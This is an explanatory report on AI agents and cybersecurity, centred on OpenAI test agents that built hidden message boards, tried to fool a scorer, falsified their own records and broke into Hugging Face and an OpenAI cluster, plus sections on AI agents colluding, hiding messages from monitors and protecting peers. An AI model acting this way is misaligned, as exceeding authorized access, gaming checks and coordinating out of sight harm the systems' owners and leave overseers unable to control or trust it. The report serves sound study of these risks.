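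These numbers make the gap look simpler than it is. Many of the findings are unconfirmed. Of the 7,349 on the public list, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent 4,866 of the rest to the developers responsible. In October, Anthropic said it had too few people to check its models' findings. It has also sent thousands of unchecked reports to developers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

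The list also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found part of it unsupported. Some of those partners are fixing flaws much faster than before. Microsoft fixed more in October 2026 than in any earlier full year, according to NDTV, and Google released 3,686 security fixes for Chrome on computers between January and October, against 270 in all of 2025. So the shortage of fixes is worst where a few volunteers maintain widely used software.

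### People still chose the targets

Many of the AI-aided attacks of late 2026 did not need new flaws. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks using autonomous tools, some of which caused break-ins or took services down. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the tools exploited old, simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, that might have gone unnoticed for years but that AI can find in minutes. Attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Software updates don't fix a weak password, so it stays exploitable until its owner changes it, and AI has made it less likely to go unnoticed in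 the meantime.

The US reports describe a similar change. One of the testing tools, Artex, can take attackers from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI advisory summarised in Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* (2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers were using AI, with limited human involvement, at various stages of attacks on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that officials suspect hackers affiliated with China of using Artex to enter several US government systems, including an unclassified one at the CIA. China rejects the allegation.

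In July, attackers used a team of agents against Taiwanese government systems. They broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). A column in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian says up to eight agents ran at once. Taiwan's digital ministry described the operation as a mix of manual work and agents. Security researcher Cris Thomas warned against exaggerating the agents' power in The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, because a person still had to choose the targets.

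People apparently started the attack in all of these cases, as they did with the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The attacks are strong evidence for the arms-race version of the warning, in which people decide to attack and agents make the attacks fast. They also show that agents can do much of the work of a break-in, which matters to every version of the warning. But we can learn almost nothing from them about how often an agent would start an attack by itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

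### Will defenders let agents act alone?

If attackers can gain privileged access in three hours, a security team that takes four hours to approve a response will often be too late. This is the main reason to expect the arms race to reduce human oversight.

Suppose a company receives 100 alarms, of which 5 are real attacks. Waiting for a person to approve each response allows $20,000 of extra damage per real attack, or $100,000 in total. An agent that immediately locks every suspicious account prevents that damage but also locks out 95 innocent users. If each mistake costs $500, the total is $47,500, and letting the agent act is cheaper. If each mistake instead stops a hospital system and costs $10,000, the total is $950,000, and waiting for a person is cheaper. But if faster attackers raise the damage from waiting to $250,000 per attack, or $1.25 million in total, even the hospital has a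 financial reason to give the agent more power, although the agent is no more reliable than before.

Automatic defence is already common in a limited form. For years, security products have blocked suspicious files and isolated infected computers without waiting for approval. Some, including Microsoft's Defender, can also disable a user's account, as the record-keeping agent did in the delivery example, so that part of the example is quite realistic. Newer AI systems mostly find flaws and propose repairs. A British pilot project used leading AI models to search government code and found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

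Organisations seem to be more cautious about letting agents change live systems. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon says the main obstacle is organisational rather than technical. Defenders, unlike attackers, care if they break something, so autonomous defence may struggle to keep up. The NCSC therefore advises defenders to automate the least risky actions first, which often involve advising a person rather than changing anything. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that in August the NCSC also told organisations to keep active human oversight of agents and to be able to shut them down.

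Defenders are also under pressure to automate. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a five-year national programme for automated defence, and has committed £60 million to its first phase, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Some of its agents would search for weaknesses and others would respond to threats in real time. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout argues that teams working at human speed will struggle to keep up with automated attacks. He also warns that in hospitals and other critical places, the wrong defensive action can disrupt as much as an attack. Welchia is an example of such disruption from before AI.

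Defenders are under pressure to delegate work to AI agents, but there is little evidence so far that they have lost control as a result. They mostly delegate the search for flaws and a narrow range of responses that people can reverse. The incentive to delegate will grow as attacks speed up, though, and the calculation above gives a company no reason to stop once its agents become hard to follow.

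### Hacking back

A defending agent that goes beyond its own company's systems faces legal limits. US law broadly bars private parties from hacking other people's systems, with some exceptions for law enforcement, as KERA News' *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) explains. This ban covers most hacking back. In the delivery example, the record-keeping agent could lawfully lock an account if its company controlled the system, but the clean-up agent probably broke the law when it used a flaw to get back in.

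In August 2026, President Trump made a partial exception to this limit. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which vetted US companies can spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt or destroy their systems on the government's behalf. Officials must approve each operation in writing beforehand, and they can't approve one likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. Companies may have to set aside at least $1 million, which they lose if they break their contract.

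An agent that struck back automatically would break the rules, because written approval takes much longer than an exchange between two agents. However, the public text doesn't mention AI agents or require a person to carry out each step of an approved operation. A company that discovers it has hit an American system by mistake must stop and report it, but a fast agent could finish the operation before anybody at the company noticed the mistake.

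The programme may still make escalation more likely. Volz reports in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* that earlier administrations declined to endorse the idea partly because they feared provoking more conflict. That fear doesn't depend on AI, but agents would leave less time to correct a mistaken attack.

### The case that defenders gain more

Defenders have one large advantage because they can search their software for flaws before attackers see it. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, argues in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) that if defenders use a strong model first to find and fix flaws, attackers who later get a similar model will find far fewer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws after one such search. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing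 Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that this was more than ten times what an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable search, and that Mozilla thinks AI could eventually stop attackers from discovering flaws first.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports the view that defence can keep up with attack when software has a capable owner. Attackers and defenders increasingly use similar AI models, so they should find many of the same vulnerabilities, and companies such as Mozilla can fix the ones they find. The NCSC's evidence also supports this view, since many of the recent attacks would have failed against ordinary good security practice.

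There are serious objections to the view that defenders have the long-term advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The defenders' head start therefore matters, and it shrinks as open models improve. Companies are also adding new software quickly. Kara Sprague, who runs the security company HackerOne, argues in IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* (2026) that AI-written code and new agents have left technology as a whole less secure than a year ago. Sprague has a commercial interest in this claim because HackerOne sells security services, but if she is right, one of the conditions for the defenders' long-term advantage doesn't hold.

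Many devices never get fixes. Clubic describes a controller for supermarket refrigerators whose maker stopped issuing fixes in March 2026. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in it, and attackers are exploiting two of them. A device like that stays vulnerable however good the defenders' AI becomes.

The balance therefore depends on who is defending. The makers of major browsers and operating systems may already be gaining on attackers, while people with old devices and neglected accounts are probably falling further behind. This matters most for the warning that agents could collude, because a botnet can spread through devices that hardly anyone is defending, as Mirai did.

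## Have agents already acted beyond their operators' control?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test inside a sandbox broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents chose this target themselves, whereas people chose the targets in the hacking campaigns later that year.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and transcripts. OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own accounts.

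### A test that many agents could not pass

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its customers get, to find out the most its models could do.

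Some of the tasks had no solution, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to let an attacker in. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

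OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for days. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But they all downloaded software from a shared internal service, and each could see traces of what the others did there.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual filters against hacking.

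### How isolated agents found each other

The agents had started leaving each other messages two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file guessed that another agent might have it and left a note in the shared service asking for it. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own. By the end of the month, some had used the service to reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams had seen part of this.

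On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board, but decided that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board.

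The new agents were exchanging messages again in less than a day. The most important board began when one agent posted a request for help. It had worked out that its task was impossible because nothing else in the program used the output of the flaw. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI thinks these habits came from training. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and they apparently generalised this to situations where they didn't have the tool. Serious cases of unauthorised communication and attempts to get around the environment's limits both became more common over the training run that OpenAI examined. Some of the attempts earned a reward. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the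 set-up, copied the original and got a high score. The earlier experiments measured the same kind of reward hacking, but this agent did it with much more skill.

### From fooling a scorer to breaking into a company

Within hours of opening the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the right flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the days they spent trying to deceive it did not raise their scores.

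Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would find the flag in their transcripts and disqualify them. Some warned newcomers not to look.

A second agent had the same impossible task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. It took over the founder's notes and began assigning work, sending about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Groups of agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, interfere with the scoring and alter their own records. They made progress on all three, but by 13 July they had no general method that would have fooled the scorer they imagined.

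Some of this work needed a group, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and so can't see how the scoring works and then try again. Agents with little budget left therefore volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks but that the others could learn from. One received permission only on the condition that it accept "permadeath". When another hesitated, a fellow agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result "saves hundreds".

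The same search led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped to find Hugging Face's records of other attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. The next morning, it found a flaw that let it read files on the company's servers. After another agent confirmed the flaw and posted the method, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. By the afternoon, they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines.

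About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined, though some may have done so only briefly.

The attack had largely subsided before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July. One of these noticed that it had lost access, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

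### The damage

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company didn't know whose agents they were. When its staff tried to analyse records of the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff used an open Chinese model instead. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

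The agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of the company's code. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and no other customer content. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

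The agents did little harm, though they had enough access to do far more. The main reason they didn't seems to be that damaging Hugging Face would not have helped them pass the test.

The agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Agents running on a different unreleased model took part on the last day. They used keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service to regain control of it. This complicates the sixth premise of the warning, that agents can keep running after people cut them off, because later agents could use the earlier agents' work whether or not the earlier agents were still running.

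A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. The company connected the two incidents the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

### What the agents wrote

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons:

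| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of the agents were trying to pass a test, but two-thirds also wanted access more generally, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. They looked for power because it might help, and don't seem to have valued it for its own sake. That motive was enough to get them into another company's network.

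Many of the agents recognized that they were exceeding their authorization. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that had stopped for the same reason resumed when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

Other agents did refuse. After reading about the break-in, one wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." Some of the agents' ethical judgments were odd. During a campaign that was using stolen credentials, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as manipulation, and the first complied.

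No agent is known to have told a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no way to do it.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small trial in which the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. There was only rare and weak evidence that they wanted to deceive people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors use a different set of logs.

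The agents sometimes came into conflict. One complained that another was blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause. Another found that someone had changed its work and suspected an agent that was "reckless or malign". On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents began to publish digital signatures so that others could check who was posting. OpenAI also mentions agents that took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data, which suggests that a few acted against the rest of the group.

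### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the earlier message boards, the later break-in at OpenAI, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

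Wijk and colleagues couldn't question or test the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also couldn't read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, as many were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. They didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

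The sequence of events is fairly certain, because Hugging Face and OpenAI had matching records of the break-in. The number of messages is probably about right too. The agents' motives are less certain, because the investigators didn't check their AI readers' classifications in detail. They worry that the AI readers may have made the agents look both more innocent and better coordinated than they were.

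### Other companies' agents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The agents didn't have to break out of the test environment because Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left it connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

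Anthropic found about one incident per 47,000 records in the more than 141,000 it reviewed. That rate probably understates the danger of giving a hacking agent internet access, because most of the agents tested presumably didn't have it. In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find that models had exploited mistakes in how people set up the sandboxes, but they hadn't compromised anything outside.

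The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also published an incident report on agents' unsanctioned behaviour in hacking tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. If so, the behaviour isn't limited to one OpenAI model.

### Is a swarm just a lot of loops?

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the way people talk about the incident. He explains that an agent is a fairly simple program that runs in a loop. It sends a language model a request for the next step, carries out the answer, adds the result to its next request and repeats. After many rounds, the request becomes so long that the model handles it poorly, so the program hands single steps to new loops that start with a short request. Newport argues that an "agent swarm"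 is really this way of keeping requests short.

Newport corrected this on 1 September, after readers pointed out that it didn't fit the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had started many hundreds of loops with separate tasks, rather than a few loops that each created helpers, and these separate loops found one another. He added that the model's training in cooperation might have made this somewhat predictable.

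The correction considerably weakens his reassurance. If one program creates a swarm to manage its own work, the program's owner at least knows the swarm exists. OpenAI's agents, however, were working on unrelated tasks and formed a group that nobody had set up.

Newport's second objection is that the agents' written reasoning is poor evidence of why they acted. Studies have found that models sometimes give plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer. Their training data also includes a lot of science fiction about rebellious machines, which they may repeat. This is a good reason to be careful with the most dramatic quotations and the table of motives above.

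It doesn't explain away the agents' behaviour, though. They had valid flags within hours but kept working for days, which is very hard to understand unless something in the system represented a scorer that would reject those flags. One of Newport's readers similarly argued that describing agents as having beliefs and goals is useful when it leads to testable predictions. The writer Venkatesh Rao adds that an agent's written guess becomes an input to whatever it does next. A guess that one agent posts can also redirect the search of another agent that reads it. The false belief about the scorer seems to have spread this way.

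Newport still holds OpenAI responsible. He thinks a company that carries out thousands of a model's suggestions in sequence without supervision should expect the result to drift from what it intended, and should be liable for the damage. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US law against computer hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet and led to its author's criminal conviction.

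### Were the agents out of control?

Nearly all the serious incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it gives customers reduced its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, so the incident is poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack infrastructure.

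However, the hundredfold reduction is in each agent's chance of attacking, and companies run many agents. Suppose that without the safeguards, one agent in 50 attacks infrastructure. A group of 20,000 would then contain 400 attackers, and the safeguards would cut that to four. Four agents would achieve much less than 400, because much of the progress at OpenAI came from shared work. But a single agent opened the message board, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

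The known cases outside tests have been much smaller. They include the gym assistant that removed a stranger from a waitlist and the agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails. Their operators had given them access to real accounts, but the agents had no reason to break into a company.

The OpenAI agents clearly acted against people's wishes. Whether this was a loss of control also depends on whether people could reliably stop or correct them, and the evidence on that is mixed. The agents lost access when Hugging Face revoked it, and they stopped when OpenAI stopped the tests. OpenAI had the power to shut them down throughout, but for most of July it didn't know what they were doing.

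Correcting the agents was harder than stopping them. OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July, closed the holes it knew about, wiped the messages and started again with new agents. The new agents had no messages from the old ones, but the main model had gone through training while the earlier boards existed. The new agents rebuilt the board, found new holes and went further than before.

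## Would rival agents hold one another in check or join forces?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their discoveries and volunteered for each other's experiments, while the three Claude agents with clashing programming jobs wrote malware against one another. It may seem that people need to worry about only one of these behaviours, because agents that are fighting each other can't easily combine against anyone else. Some researchers see rivalry between AI systems as protection, because each system could expose or resist the others' misbehaviour.

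Agents can compete over one thing and cooperate on another, as companies do when they compete for customers while colluding to fix prices. They can also switch between the two within hours. Some of the Claude agents ended their fight by holding a contest, and the losers then dropped their owners' instructions. The danger to people therefore depends on both what the agents compete over and what they agree on.

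### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the ways a group of agents can fail by whether their goals agree and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict means agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. By this definition, a conflict doesn't have to involve an attack. In one experiment, 15 language models had to share resources such as the fish in a lake, and even the best models used up the resource in nearly half the cases.

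Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Sellers in a market are supposed to compete, and an AI system that checks another's work is supposed to find its faults. Hammond and colleagues don't think collusion requires intent or a spoken agreement, since a program can learn that matching a rival's price is profitable. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse as the systems become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals.

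### The case for rivalry

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the most detailed argument that AI systems can check one another's work. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", many systems with limited tasks instead of one all-purpose superintelligent agent. Some systems would propose answers and others would criticise them. In a later version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, people choose between the competing plans. No single system has to be trustworthy, because any one critic could expose a deceptive proposal.

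Suppose each critic has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive answer. Ten independent critics would expose it about 97 per cent of the time. If the ten are so alike that they always react in the same way, the chance is still 30 per cent. Giving every critic a veto would also block more honest answers. If each critic wrongly objects to 5 per cent of honest answers, ten independent critics will block about 40 per cent of them.

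Drexler thinks only some groups of AI systems would police themselves. His argument is about systems that answer questions, and it assumes that designers control what information reaches each one. It is much harder to apply to an agent with a web browser and a shared server.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that if somebody builds a badly behaved AI, "smarter, good AIs" will take it down, as police or armies would. This requires the good systems to stay ahead, which LeCun thought open development would achieve. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons anyway, which is true but does little to answer the objection.

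According to Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun has since left Meta and still thinks that fears about AI are overblown. But French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes him attacking AI's "monoculture", the industry's concentration on one kind of model. That complaint matters for the police analogy because, if the good and bad systems share weaknesses, a flaw that corrupts one may corrupt the other.

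Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more worried than LeCun. Bitcoinist quotes Buterin's view that a good outcome isn't automatic when superintelligence could be as little as five years away. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) favours speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power instead of concentrating it. He compares the result to democratic Switzerland rather than to a land of feudal lords and castles.

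Much of this protection, such as air filters, would work whether or not AI systems check one another. In *My response to AI 2027*, a reply to a fictional forecast of an AI takeover, Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. But AI may design and run many of the defences, and if the best systems were already cooperating against people, they could supply defences that don't work.

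### Whose side would a rival take?

A rival of a dangerous agent protects people only if it takes their side. Suppose two agents and a group of people compete for resources worth 100, and any two of the three parties can defeat the third. The agents could join forces and take 50 each. But the people could offer one agent 60 and keep 40, which gives that agent more than 50 and the people more than nothing. The other agent could then make a better offer to either of them. Because some pair can always improve on any division, the game gives the agents no more reason to ally with each other than with the people.

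The result changes if one pair can make more reliable promises than the others. Agents that could inspect each other's code might trust one another more than they trust people, who can't be inspected this way. The result also changes if people become too weak to help an ally win, because neither agent would have any reason to bargain with them. The balance-of-power argument therefore works only while people control something the agents need, such as electricity or permissions, and can make believable promises about it.

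This game applies to agents that want resources for themselves, and there is little evidence that today's agents do. But a similar problem arises for agents that only want to finish their tasks. A rival agent will report misconduct if its training or instructions make that worthwhile, and the agents at OpenAI show that we can't assume they do. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and none is known to have told a person. If each had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of telling someone, at least one would almost certainly have done so.

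### Sellers that stopped competing

Anthropic used a pricing game to test cooperation between rivals. Three to eight Claude agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

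Rivals might collude because it can earn them more than competing. Suppose four sellers who keep prices high make a total profit of 100 per round, or 25 each. A seller that slightly undercuts the others can take nearly the whole 100 once, but if the others then cut their prices to cost, nobody makes a profit again. Keeping prices high is therefore more profitable if the seller expects more than four rounds. With eight sellers, it takes more than eight. Extra competitors make collusion harder, but it can still be profitable if the game lasts long enough.

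The game also shows which of Drexler's safeguards were missing. Drexler listed conditions that help or disrupt collusion, and added communication in the later version:

| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Anthropic's pricing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Three to eight |
| Effect of one refusal | The others can carry on | The whole scheme fails | One seller could start a price war |
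| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | All Claude, but each wanted its own profit |
| Communication | Free | Restricted | Private channel in some versions only |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once and mostly hidden | Repeated, with public prices |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Each knew the others' costs |

The sellers stopped competing even though their interests were opposed and any one of them could have broken the agreement. Restricting communication didn't help, because they could get all the information they needed from the public prices. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on rivalry alone, but it doesn't refute Drexler's proposal, in which the critics would make one-off decisions and couldn't watch each other. The sellers also weren't hiding a plan to harm anyone. They were following an instruction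 to make money in a game with simulated customers.

Pricing software may already have colluded at the expense of real customers. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use software that adjusts prices automatically. A study described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. The evidence of collusion is indirect because it comes from prices, not from the programs' workings. But the larger rise where two stations competed fits the theory that collusion is easiest to sustain between two sellers. These programs were also much less capable than today's agents.

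### Why copies agree, and fail together

Two copies of a model differ only in what they have read during the task and in the software around them, whereas two people also bring different memories and temperaments to a decision. Anthropic found that when the copies' reading and software match, they often do the same thing, even if they have countless options. In one test, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When asked to write short fiction on any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

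This likeness can make cooperation easy, because a copy can guess what another copy will do without asking. It may also help agents to keep secrets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which Motwani and colleagues (2024) had language models hide messages in innocent-looking text while another model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent. Both models are long obsolete, so the improvement from one to the other matters more than the exact rates. The success rate rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked. Copies share a lot of background knowledge, but a watcher that is also a copy would share it too.

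This similarity can also ruin the results for every agent. In the job-queue test, agents flooded a shared system, and in one run only about one request in 20,500 succeeded. The agents were not attacking one another. Each took a step that might have worked if no other agent had taken it. In another test, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to each other.

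The worst case for the balance-of-power argument is a shared mistake that looks like successful checking. If five copies of a model review a plan and all approve it, a manager may feel five times as confident. The Gradient Institute points out that when every agent has the same blind spot, a failure can be indistinguishable from real agreement. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family.

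Giving reviewers different information, as Drexler suggests, can also make a group vote much less reliable than one well-informed reviewer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models managed only 17 to 36 per cent, because they settled on what everybody already knew. This supports Drexler's idea that a single critic should be able to stop a plan, provided that the critic speaks up.

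### Would agents from different developers cooperate?

Differences in training can prevent agents from cooperating. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as drivers do in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as drivers do in India. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. But they had no chance to discuss what to do. Modern agents can explain their plans to each other in plain English, so a single message may be enough to overcome this kind of obstacle.

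There is no good evidence yet of agents from rival developers colluding against people. The nearest case is the attack on Hugging Face, which involved two different models, both trained by OpenAI. Anderson describes similar behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a UK government test, where copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs and used accounts that other agents had created. One of the agents pressured a volunteer developer to accept malicious code. If models from two companies each learned to find partners where nobody had provided any, an agent from one company might well accept help from an agent from the other, though this is an inference.

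Rival sellers can coordinate with even less in common. An agent can match a public price without sharing training or exchanging messages with its competitors, as long as it has reason to think they will respond to what it does. Using agents from different developers should therefore make a hidden conspiracy harder and shared blind spots rarer, but it probably gives much less protection where agents can see each other's moves and meet repeatedly.

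Models might also protect each other without gaining anything. Some researchers worry about "peer-preservation", in which a model acts to stop people from shutting down another AI system. A model could learn this from human writing, which has many examples of people standing by their colleagues. Rivalry between companies would do little to prevent this if they all trained their models on much the same text.

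### Safe agents in an unsafe group

As with corrigibility, tests of single agents can't settle how a group will behave. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues' finding that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. At OpenAI, one agent carried on with the attack partly because its peers were doing it. It isn't clear how strong this influence was because, as Anderson notes, agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have attracted badly behaved agents more than it caused bad behaviour.

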